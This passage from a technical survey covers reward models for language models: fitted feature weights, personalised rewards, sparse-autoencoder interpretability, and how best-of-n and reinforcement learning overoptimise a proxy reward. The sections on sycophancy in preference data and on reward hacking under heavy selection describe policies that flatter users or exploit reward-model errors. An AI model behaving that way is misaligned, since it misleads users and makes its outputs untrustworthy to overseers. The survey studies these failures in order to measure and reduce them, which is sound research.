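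Li and colleagues also offer a proof that fitting weights to preferences would give a high-entropy rule almost no weight. The proof shows that if a rule's ratings are unrelated to which response people preferred, the gradient for its weight stays near zero. But it assumes that maximum entropy implies such ratings, which isn't true in general. A rule could spread its ratings evenly from 0 to 1 and always give the preferred response the higher one. Conversely, a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and so gets the largest weight, though it doesn't distinguish between responses. The extended version acknowledges this second case but describes it as unlikely with a capable grader. The link between entropy and accuracy is thus an observation about particular graders and safety datasets, and a developer should check it before relying on it elsewhere.

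With a second starting model, ENCORE scored 83.1% and equal weights scored 77.7%. However, the five task accuracies listed for ENCORE in that test are identical to those the extended version lists for a different variant on the first model, where the average is 87.3%. At least one of the two rows must contain a mistake, so this replication adds little evidence.

### Learning from ratings and comparisons together

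ArmoRM learns its ratings on top of a frozen network, so the ratings cannot improve the features. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026, trained the whole network on both kinds of data at once. Two linear layers share one hidden state. One layer, w, gives a single score and learns from preference pairs, while the other, V, predicts the ratings:

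loss = average of −log σ(w · [h(x,A) − h(x,B)]) + average of ‖Vᵀh(x,y) − ratings‖²

where A is the preferred response. The pairs and the rated responses can come from different datasets. For ratings, the team mostly used HelpSteer2, in which people scored about 20,000 responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

The case for sharing parameters is that ratings show why a response won, but careful human ratings are scarce, while preference pairs are plentiful. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the ratings tend to rise with overall preference, the second task adds information about the shared parameters and reduces the error of both layers in large samples.

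Joint training improved both layers. With Mistral 7B as the starting model and 40,000 preference pairs, it raised the single score's RewardBench accuracy from 68.5% to 77.8%, and the accuracy from averaging the predicted ratings from 66.0% to 79.9%. Part of this gain could come from more data, since each joint model was trained on two datasets and each ordinary one on only one. In a fairer test, the preference pairs were derived from the ratings, so both models learned from the same responses. Joint training still raised the ratings layer's accuracy, but only from 51.3% to 56.8%, where guessing gives about 50%.

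The paper's abstract highlights a 7-billion-parameter model that beat one with 70 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 89.0 against 88.8, and it had 40,000 extra preference pairs and a gate like ArmoRM's.

The more important tests measure what happens when a policy optimises the score on unfamiliar prompts. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on one collection of pairs, took the prompts for optimisation from another, and measured the results with a separate "gold" reward model. They trained the policy, Gemma 2B, by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to constrain it.

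An earlier remedy, ODIN, which learns separate scores for length and quality, raised the gold score under best-of-n but lowered it under reinforcement learning. Another, GRM, which trains the reward model to keep producing text as well as scores, did the opposite. Joint training raised the gold score in both tests, whether the reward was its single score or the average of that score and the predicted ratings. Training the two kinds of model separately and adding their scores helped with reinforcement learning, but in best-of-n it did worse than the ordinary reward model alone, because the ratings model was too weak.

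One possible explanation is in the predicted ratings. Under the ordinary reward model, the policy's responses were rated more complex and verbose but less helpful, correct and coherent, while all five ratings rose under the jointly trained score. These ratings come from the jointly trained model, so they are not independent evidence of quality. GPT-4o, as an outside judge, preferred the jointly trained model's policy to the ordinary one's in 75.7% of comparisons and to GRM's in 69.5%.

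The advantage is less consistent elsewhere. When the reward models used Mistral 7B, the ordinary one showed no clear sign of overoptimisation on unfamiliar prompts, although joint training still gave higher gold scores. With 400,000 training pairs, the jointly trained score was tested on held-out comparisons from two other sources. It was 83.2% accurate on the first, compared with 79.6% for GRM. On the second, it and GRM were both 73.4% accurate, slightly below the 73.7% of an ensemble of ordinary models.

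### What averaging people together hides

All the models described so far give a response the same score regardless of who is asking. When people disagree, fitting one set of weights to everyone's comparisons produces a compromise that may not match anyone's preferences.

Suppose 70% of people like answers with a worked example, with a weight of 2, and the other 30% dislike them, with a weight of −2. Each person chooses in line with their own taste 88% of the time. Over the whole group, the response with the example wins 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 65.2% of comparisons, so a pooled fit gives the feature a weight of ln(0.652/0.348), about 0.63. A group in which everyone mildly liked examples would produce the same data. If the group were split evenly, the fitted weight would be zero, the same as if nobody cared about examples.

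Optimisation makes this worse because the sign of even a small weight can decide which response scores highest. If two responses are otherwise equal, best-of-n will choose the one with the worked example for everyone, including the 30% who dislike it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dilemma for a group split 51% to 49%. Always giving the majority's choice leaves 49% of people dissatisfied every time, while choosing at random in proportion to the votes leaves everyone dissatisfied about half the time.

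They also express the loss as a formula. Let q be the chance that a particular person prefers response A. A system that gives everyone the same response satisfies people at a rate of at most max(E[q], 1 − E[q]), where E is the average over people. A system that chooses for each person can reach E[max(q, 1 − q)], which is never lower. In the example above, the two rates are 65% and 88%.

Recording which labeller made each choice is enough to distinguish differences in taste from mistakes. A labeller who consistently rejects worked examples has a different taste, while one who rejects them occasionally may only be making mistakes. InstructGPT's labellers disagreed with one another about 27% of the time, but that pooled figure alone doesn't show whether the disagreement came from taste or mistakes.

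### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues give every person h a separate weight vector over one shared set of features:

r_h(x,y) = w_h · φ(x,y)

A neural network computes the features φ. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the network and one weight vector per labeller at the same time, with each labeller identified by an anonymous ID. Nobody has to name the features or explain their choices.

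When a new user arrives, the system freezes φ, including the network's two billion parameters, and fits only that user's weights. Because the features are fixed numbers, this is the logistic regression described earlier, with a convex loss and perhaps 32 weights to find. A user can supply the data by ranking a few dozen pairs. Two other teams developed nearly the same design at the same time, under the names PReF and LoRe.

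The theory behind the method says how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose m people each judge n pairs. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on those pairs differs from the average loss over the whole population by at most

(1/3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

The loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within measures how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, and V_between measures how much each person's average loss varies from person to person. Only V_within is divided by n, so more comparisons from the same people cannot remove the error from sampling too few people. The table uses illustrative values of V_within = 0.04, V_between = 0.01 and δ = 0.05.

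| People | Comparisons per person | Largest likely error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 100 | unlimited | 0.042 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.006 |

For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a newly sampled person. But one comparison is far too little to fit someone's personal weights, so in practice it is better to recruit more people once each has supplied enough comparisons for that fit. Barreto and colleagues also show that if everyone has the same preferences, the larger model with personal weights has no advantage and may need more data to reach the same accuracy.

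### How much personal weights gain

Barreto and colleagues simulated their users to control how much the users disagreed. They defined 13 features that a program can compute exactly, including length, the share of adverbs and the share of words repeated from the prompt. Each simulated person either likes or dislikes each feature, so there are 8,192 possible people. The reward model, built on Gemma 2B, learned 32 features of its own from the choices of 60 simulated labellers, without being given the original 13. The team then tested it on 500 new users.

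| Comparisons from the new user | Accuracy in predicting that user's choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A reward model with the same weights for everyone was right 62.6% of the time. Personal weights were worse than average ones after five comparisons but clearly better after ten. A system could start each user at the average weights and adjust them only as evidence accumulates, though the paper doesn't test this.

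Learning the features from data that identified each labeller also mattered. When the team fitted personal weights to the ordinary reward model's features instead, accuracy after ten comparisons was only 62.9%. One explanation is that training on pooled data does little to make a network compute features that some people like and others dislike, because their preferences cancel out. The test wasn't entirely even, though, because the ordinary model had 1,024 features, and ten comparisons constrain 1,024 weights much less than they constrain 32.

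Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o did no better than chance when given ten of the user's past choices in the prompt. Both models are now old, and the simulated tastes were strange, such as a liking for vowels.

The team also ran a test closer to real preferences, using existing reward models in place of users. They kept only the comparisons on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority, held out one model at a time, and gave the system 50 of the held-out model's choices. Personal weights matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. Each reward model represented an average over many people, which probably hid some of the disagreement. None of the paper's experiments used individual human users, although the PReF team ran a small experiment that did.

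Predicting a person's preferences more accurately does not always make a reward model better. Barreto and colleagues warn that personalised models may flatter users and reinforce their existing opinions, and they recommend collecting data in a way that separates differences of taste from denial of facts. Because the model is linear, developers can easily add a safeguard by including hand-written features for qualities such as safety and factuality alongside the learned ones. They can then fix the weights on the hand-written features for everyone and let each user's comparisons set the rest.

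## Finding out what a trained reward model rewards

When people choose a reward model's features, they know which feature each fitted weight applies to. A neural reward model outputs only a score, so developers who want to know what it rewards have to recover the features and weights after training. They can label responses on named features and see which labels predict the preferences, or break the network's hidden state into features and read the weight on each. Researchers have also translated weights into sentences that people can check and correct.

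### Regressing preferences on named features

The regression takes preference pairs, with a record of which response in each pair has more of each feature, and returns one weight per feature. This is the same logistic regression that fits a linear reward model, but here the developer wants to read the weights rather than use them to score new responses. If the preferences come from people, the weights describe what the data would teach a reward model. To study a trained reward model, the developer can replace each human choice with the response that the model scores higher.

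Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used this method to test whether human choices encourage sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, and coded each comparison as +1, 0 or −1. The fitted model predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, compared with about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

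No single feature dominated, and the largest effects raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, equivalent to a weight of 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though its rank varied with the settings. Truthfulness also helped a response win. Sharma and colleagues reported a single joint effect for agreement with views the user stated and views the user implied, because the estimated weights of these two features were more strongly correlated than those of any other pair.

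A positive weight on agreement does not prove that people reward flattery, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had a grader judge how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the more agreeable response was preferred, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one was.

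| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma and colleagues used, people favoured agreement much more for valid or contested claims than for invalid moral ones. A feature called "matches the user's beliefs" therefore partly measures whether a response is correct. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots, the preference for agreement was strongest for invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even when people prefer agreement for good reasons, a model trained on their choices may learn to reward agreement in general.

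### Having a language model write the principles

A regression on named features can find only the preferences that someone thought to name. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model suggest explanations for the preferences. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge responses. The inverse method starts from the judgements and produces the list.

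A language model reads each pair and the recorded choice, then proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies every remaining principle to the pairs, and the program ranks the principles by how many choices they predict correctly minus how many they predict incorrectly. The constitution is an ordered list of the top few principles, without numerical weights.

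Findeis and colleagues test a constitution by giving it to a language model and counting how many of the original choices the model reproduces. On ordinary human preferences the constitution made little difference, because the model's own choices already matched most of them. They therefore also reversed every label. With 324 pairs for training and 324 for testing, the constitution raised agreement with the reversed labels from 34% to 61%. The constitution helped, but reversing the model's usual choices would have scored 66%. They describe their constitutions as lossy, because they leave out part of the data, and non-unique, because other lists could fit the data as well.

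### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. It works in three steps:

1. The encoder computes one number, or activation, for every direction in the dictionary.
2. The program keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector.

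Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary to make the rebuilt vector as close as possible to the original. If h is the original vector, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction and b is a constant vector, then

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, with at most K of the z's above zero

If a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activations for the vector (3, 4) are its dot products with those directions: 3, 4 and 5. With K = 1, the network keeps only the largest activation, 5, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds (3, 4) exactly. Because the network can use only a few directions at a time, it tends to learn directions that each correspond to one recurring pattern. Researchers name a direction by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and asking a language model what they have in common.

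*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find the features for a regression. The team turned each response into a vector with an embedding model and took the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The autoencoder expressed this difference with an average of 4 active features out of 32. GPT-5 named each feature from five pairs that activated it strongly. To check each name, the team had a smaller model use it to judge held-out pairs, and kept the name only if these judgements correlated with the feature's activations. They then ran a logistic regression on the features, with the difference in length as an extra variable.

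The table shows some of the results. The change in win rate compares responses that have the feature with equally long responses that don't.

| Dataset | Feature | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% | 13% |
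| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14% | 9% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes helped a response on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes datasets may fit one weight to opposite preferences. The autoencoder doesn't use preference labels, so a developer can run it before paying for labels, to check whether the responses differ in the ways the labels are supposed to measure.

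The sparse features achieved, on average across the seven datasets, about two-thirds of a neural reward model's improvement over chance. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics, so the weights don't measure how much people value correctness. Their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as an older method, inverse constitutional AI, which missed the preference against refusals.

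### SARM, a reward model with readable features

A sparse autoencoder can also go inside the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, call their design SARM. The AAAI conference published it in March 2026. The team trained an autoencoder on hidden states from the middle layer of Llama 3, using 50 million passages of ordinary text. They then discarded the upper half of the language model and put a linear layer on top of the sparse activations:

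r(x,y) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this gives 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response. The team froze the encoder and trained the weights and the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Training the lower layers changes the vectors that reach the encoder, so a feature may not keep its original meaning. The team therefore had GPT-4o name the features from texts that activated them in the finished reward model.

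| Feature | GPT-4o's name | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +0.000801 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +0.000706 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −0.000828 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −0.000877 |

The weights have the signs a developer would hope for, but some of the feature names are doubtful. One of the three texts given for "ethical considerations" is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Another is a warning never to ask for sensitive information by email. The feature may respond partly to a polite assistant's stock phrases, in which case its positive weight would reward a manner of speaking as well as ethical content.

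SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2 with 4.3 billion parameters, compared with 71.8 for an ordinary Skywork reward model with 7.5 billion. The paper calls this the best result among the models it compares, but it leaves out the Skywork model that scored 84.1 in the benchmark's own paper. When the team replaced the trained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size and trained that layer, the score fell to 68.4. The autoencoder's directions therefore help predict preferences, although this experiment doesn't test whether their names are right.

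### What sparse activations lose

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *SparseRM* that sparse activations are a relatively weak input for a reward model. They left the language model unchanged and used an autoencoder trained by others. They compared how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected responses, then selected the 128 features most associated with preferred responses and the 128 most associated with rejected ones. They multiplied the hidden state by each selected feature's direction, instead of using the feature's activation, and fed the results, called projections, into a small network that computed the score.

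In the earlier example, the activations are 0, 0 and 5, but the projections are 3, 4 and 5. The zeros don't show how strongly the vector points in the two directions that the program dropped. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Gemma 2 9B from four kinds of input. The first two datasets concern safety and the third concerns truthful answers.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
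|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse activations | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| Projections onto selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

The sparse activations did no better overall than random directions. The selected directions almost matched the whole hidden state, and when Liu and colleagues used each reward model to filter training data for a policy, the selected directions gave results 0.3 to 1.2 points better. However, the score is harder to interpret, because all 256 projections contribute to it and the small network combines them nonlinearly, so no feature has a single weight.

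### Measuring an ordinary reward model

SARM and SparseRM are new reward models, but a developer may want to inspect an existing one. The software library in Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, starts from the final linear layer, r = w · h. Substituting the autoencoder's sum for h gives

r ≈ w · b + z₁(w · d₁) + z₂(w · d₂) + …

The effective weight on feature i is therefore w · dᵢ, which a developer can compute without running the reward model. Nadaf's library includes the tools for this calculation, but the paper lists the experiment as future work.

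Nadaf instead measured how much each part of two reward models, ArmoRM and an 8-billion-parameter model from Skywork, contributes to the score. Each model has 32 layers with two components per layer, and the final hidden state is the sum of the outputs of all 64 components. Multiplying each output by w gives that component's contribution to the score. The last component was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs for every quality tested.

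For the second measurement, Nadaf replaced one component's output for the preferred response with its output for the rejected response, then recorded how much the score changed. The two measurements did not rank the components similarly. Their average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, so a component's contribution is not a reliable guide to how much the score depends on it. In one Skywork example, the last component contributed the most to the score, 5.60, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing a component in the first layer caused the largest change, 30.31.

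These correlations come from only three pairs per reward model. Some disagreement is also unsurprising, because every later layer depends on the first, so damaging the first layer may disrupt how the model processes the text without showing what it rewards. For ArmoRM, the library averages the 19 objectives' directions by default, which ignores the gate that sets their weights for each prompt.

Nadaf also looked for directions that represent named concepts by comparing hidden states for contrasting texts. In the Skywork model, the direction for agreement aligned most closely with w, and adding it to the hidden state raised the score. Yet the same model scored sycophantic responses far below the alternatives in two test pairs. The directions for confidence and for hedging, which are near opposites, also both aligned positively with w. All these directions may align with w because they share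 something else, such as general fluency.

### Turning weights into sentences

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe a method that lets people correct what a model has inferred about them. The method finds features in a collection of options, such as films, without preference labels. A language model gives reasons for choosing each of two options and condenses the reasons into a short list of features, such as emotional depth or humour. It judges which option in a pair has more of each feature, and a Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgements into a score for each option on each feature. Finally, a linear regression finds the direction in an embedding model's 4,096-number vectors that best predicts each feature's scores.

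Each named dimension now has a direction, so the program can express the difference between two options as ten numbers and fit ten weights to a person's choices. After each choice, it shows the person what it would infer about three of the dimensions, on a scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". In one version of the experiment, people could keep or remove each inference, and in another they could change its level. The program averages the answers into a list of stated weights, w̄, and fits the final weights by minimising

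loss = −Σₜ log σ(w · Δₜ) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (μ/2)‖w − w̄‖²

where Δₜ is the chosen option's ten numbers minus the other option's. The last term is a form of regularisation that pulls the weights towards what the person stated instead of towards zero. It matters most when there are few choices to learn from.

In a test of this, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films, each making 20 choices. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out choices, in percentage points. The first row compares named directions with random ones, and the other two show the effect of adding people's edits to the named directions.

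| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named directions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| People keep or remove each inference | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| People change the level | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Ten random directions are a weak baseline, but the named directions also matched or beat the ten directions along which the options vary most. Using directions that people can understand therefore did not reduce accuracy in these two domains.

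In every condition, people preferred the summary of their tastes that included their edits. This was true even for films in the keep-or-remove version, where the edits did not improve predictions, so people's approval of a description is weak evidence that it is accurate. Wojtowicz and colleagues also found dimensions for chatbot responses, such as conciseness and structure, but did not test them with people. These dimensions covered only 6% of the variation between responses, compared with 14–17% in the other domains.

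### Why a weight can mislead

As with the compositional models, how far a feature moves the score depends on its typical values as well as its weight. SARM's weight for harmful advice is larger than its weight for calculations, but if the harmful-advice feature had an activation of 10 and the calculations feature had one of 40, calculations would move the score more than three times as far.

Standardising the features, as Movva and colleagues did, puts them on the same scale but makes each weight depend on how often the feature differs between the two responses. Suppose two features, each coded +1, 0 or −1, have the same effect whenever they appear, but one differs between the responses in 64% of pairs and the other in 4%. If each feature favours the two sides equally often, the standard deviations are 0.8 and 0.2, so the rarer feature's standardised weight is a quarter of the other's. A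 policy that learned to produce the rarer feature in every response would still gain as much from it as from the more common one. Individual weights are also unreliable when features are correlated, as Sharma and colleagues found with stated and implied views.

Readers can misinterpret even a correct weight. When Movva and colleagues read the Community Alignment examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. This probably explains the result better than a dislike of environmentalism, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model fitted to these data could still penalise the subject where it is relevant.

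Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, tested whether features that seemed to represent good reasoning had simpler explanations. They collected 1,000 reasoning texts that had received high rewards in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had received low ones, then trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model's activations for these texts. The features that differed most between the two groups separated them well, with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means tight, distant clusters and 0 means overlapping ones.

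The high-reward texts were also longer, with a median of 1,211 words compared with 453 for the other group, and more of them put a final answer in a box (99% compared with 69%). The researchers trained simple classifiers to separate the two groups without using the autoencoder. The table shows their AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| All words and phrases | 0.84 |
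| Words and phrases, without digits or answer formatting | 0.83 |
| Length, finished reasoning and boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

So three signs of a finished answer account for more than half of the text classifier's improvement over guessing. The 0.79 was also inflated, because the researchers had chosen the features for how well they separated the same texts. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005, and an autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no feature that passed their threshold.

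Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation mostly reflects whether the solution is complete. Their evidence rules out reading it simply as reasoning quality, but it is less certain that completeness explains most of it. The AUC of 0.70 varied by about 0.20 across test splits, and the words still separated the groups after the researchers removed the formatting cues. A developer who finds a "good reasoning" feature in a reward model can run the same check by first predicting the scores from length and format alone.

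A feature may also predict a score without causing it, and only an intervention can show whether it does cause it. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, trained a small network to turn a language model's sparse features up or down so that the model would favour the preferred responses in a dataset. They then cancelled the network's changes to one group of features at a time. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the preference loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 when they cancelled the changes to features for style and formatting, and to 2.63 when they cancelled the changes to features for ethics, safety and honesty.

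Style also mattered more in the 9-billion-parameter model, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 and 3.21 respectively. However, the network had seriously damaged that model, whose score on a mathematics test fell from 75.7% to zero. The experiment also measured what helps a policy fit preference data, which may differ from what a separate reward model would reward.

### What editing a weight has changed

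Zhang and colleagues tested an edit in SARM. They found the feature most closely associated with safe answers, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in RewardBench 2. Scores for the preferred answers to safety prompts rose, while the other scores barely changed. The second result is more informative, because the rise follows arithmetically from multiplying the weight of a feature that is active in those preferred answers. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the edit improved the ranking of responses, and they did not train a policy on the edited score.

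Movva and colleagues corrected the data instead of the weights. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest values of the refusal feature and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below chance, to 46.2%, with no significant change in performance on the other subjects. This improvement on a separate test is stronger evidence that the feature's name was useful.

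Nadaf proposes removing an unwanted concept from the final layer. If w is the layer's weight vector and v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the new weights are w − (w · v)v, and moving the hidden state along v no longer changes the score. If the directions for agreement, confidence and hedging share a common part, this edit would also remove some of that part. Nadaf leaves open whether a policy trained on the edited reward model would stop showing the unwanted behaviour. The closest evidence comes from Baldo and colleagues, whose penalties reduced the habits they targeted, but those penalties were added to the score and left the reward model's weights unchanged.

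## Why picking the highest score magnifies the model's errors

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor high-scoring responses, which are overrated more often than the policy's responses as a whole.

### How much quality selection buys

Suppose the true reward and the proxy are weighted sums of the same features, with weights w* and w. A feature that the reward model lacks has a weight of zero in w, and one that people don't care about has a weight of zero in w*. Let Σ now be the covariance matrix of the features over the starting policy's responses to a prompt, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The correlation between the two rewards is then

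ρ = w*ᵀΣw / √(w*ᵀΣw* × wᵀΣw)

If the two rewards are jointly normal (Gaussian), a response whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average has an expected true reward ρz standard deviations above average. On average, the highest of n scores lies m(n) standard deviations above the mean, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore

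average gain in true reward = ρ × m(n) standard deviations

The value of m(n) is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 3.24 for n = 1,000, so each further gain takes many more samples.

No other method can do much better for the same KL divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. If a policy has a divergence of K from its starting point, then for every t > 0 its average gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. Choosing t = √(2K)/σ makes this limit as small as possible:

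gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Best-of-1,000 has a divergence of about 5.9, so the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and selection on the true reward itself would reach 3.24.

### A small weight on a feature that varies widely

In the two-feature example, correctness has a weight of 2.0 and length has a weight of 0.4 per hundred words. Suppose people care only about correctness, and that it varies independently of length. Correctness has to be a graded score here, because a feature that is always 0 or 1 can't follow a normal distribution. If its standard deviation is 0.5, it contributes a spread of 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.0 to the score. If the standard deviation of length is 300 words, length contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The correlation is

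ρ = 1.0 / √(1.0² + 1.2²) = 0.64

Best-of-16 then raises quality by 0.64 × 1.77 = 1.13 standard deviations and makes the answer about 410 words longer. Best-of-1,000 raises quality by 2.07 standard deviations and adds about 750 words. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.5 gives nearly the same result as best-of-1,000, raising quality by 2.0 standard deviations and adding 720 words.

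Length affects selection more than quality does, despite its small weight, because lengths vary widely. If the standard deviation of length were only 100 words, the same weights would give ρ = 0.93. Best-of-16 would then raise quality by 1.64 standard deviations and add only about 66 words.

A proxy with a correlation of 0.64 to the true reward would not stand out on a benchmark. If the two rewards are jointly normal, the proxy ranks a random pair correctly with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is 72% here, about the same accuracy as the reward models that Sharma et al. and Ouyang et al. fitted to human choices.

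*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same effect as a form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. When the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise, any increase in score is part quality and part noise, in proportion to their variances. In the example, the variance is 1.0 for correctness and 1.44 for length, so each extra point of score contains 0.41 points of correctness and 0.59 points of length.

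Under these assumptions quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Allowing the features to depend on each other changes the slope, but the relationship stays linear. If correct answers tended to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.5 between the two features, ρ would drop to 0.36. At −0.9 it would be −0.15, and selection would reduce quality from the start. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a related result in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* for a normal goal and a normal error that depend on each other. If the goal varies more than the error, it rises without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among the selected items shrinks towards zero.

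Gao and colleagues observed the true reward rising and then falling, and concluded that something outside this simple model must be responsible.

### When more selection makes things worse

The condition for a fall is simple to state. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u of the proxy score, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that outscore 99% of the others. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the average true reward under best-of-n as

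V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

As n grows, the factor n uⁿ⁻¹ puts more weight on the highest scores. At n = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of scores, V can turn from rising to falling only if Q does.

A flaw that affects only the highest scores can therefore go unnoticed until n is large. Suppose a reward model is reliable except in the top 0.1% of its scores. Best-of-16 picks a response from that region 1.6% of the time, but best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. A random pair of responses includes one from the region only 0.2% of the time, so the flaw barely affects pairwise accuracy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested such a flaw with a proxy that matched the true reward except at the high end of the proxy's scores. As n increased, the true reward under best-of-n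 eventually fell.

### Features that help at first and then do harm

Q can turn down because people like a moderate amount of a feature but dislike an extreme amount, while the linear score keeps rising as the feature increases. We can add this to the example by subtracting 0.25 times the square of standardised length from quality. An answer one standard deviation longer than average then loses 0.25, and an answer two standard deviations longer loses 1.0.

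| n | Extra words | Quality gain if length doesn't matter | Quality gain if extreme lengths do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 240 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 410 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 500 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 580 | 1.61 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 2.07 | 0.52 |

Quality peaks near n = 40. This calculation ignores that selection also narrows the range of lengths, which would move the peak slightly higher. Harm grows with the square of the extra length, while the benefit grows only in proportion to m(n), so quality is certain to fall once n is large enough.

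The starting correlation is almost no use as a warning. Including the harmful term lowers ρ only from 0.64 to 0.60, because few of the starting policy's answers are long enough to lose much. Data on that policy's answers would also contain little evidence about the penalty.

This account suits text well, because people want most features of writing, such as detail, politeness and formatting, only up to a point. A designer who knows where that point is can cap the feature there, as in the earlier example of a length score that stops rising at 300 words, but the right cap probably varies with the prompt.

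### Omitted features that compete for a limited resource

Quality can also fall when the score leaves out something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study the case where everything people value draws on the same limited resource. Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People value the sum of the four. The squares of the attributes can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and screen space.

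Suppose the proxy counts only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with high diversity and well-being. The numbers below are illustrative but follow the paper's rule.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
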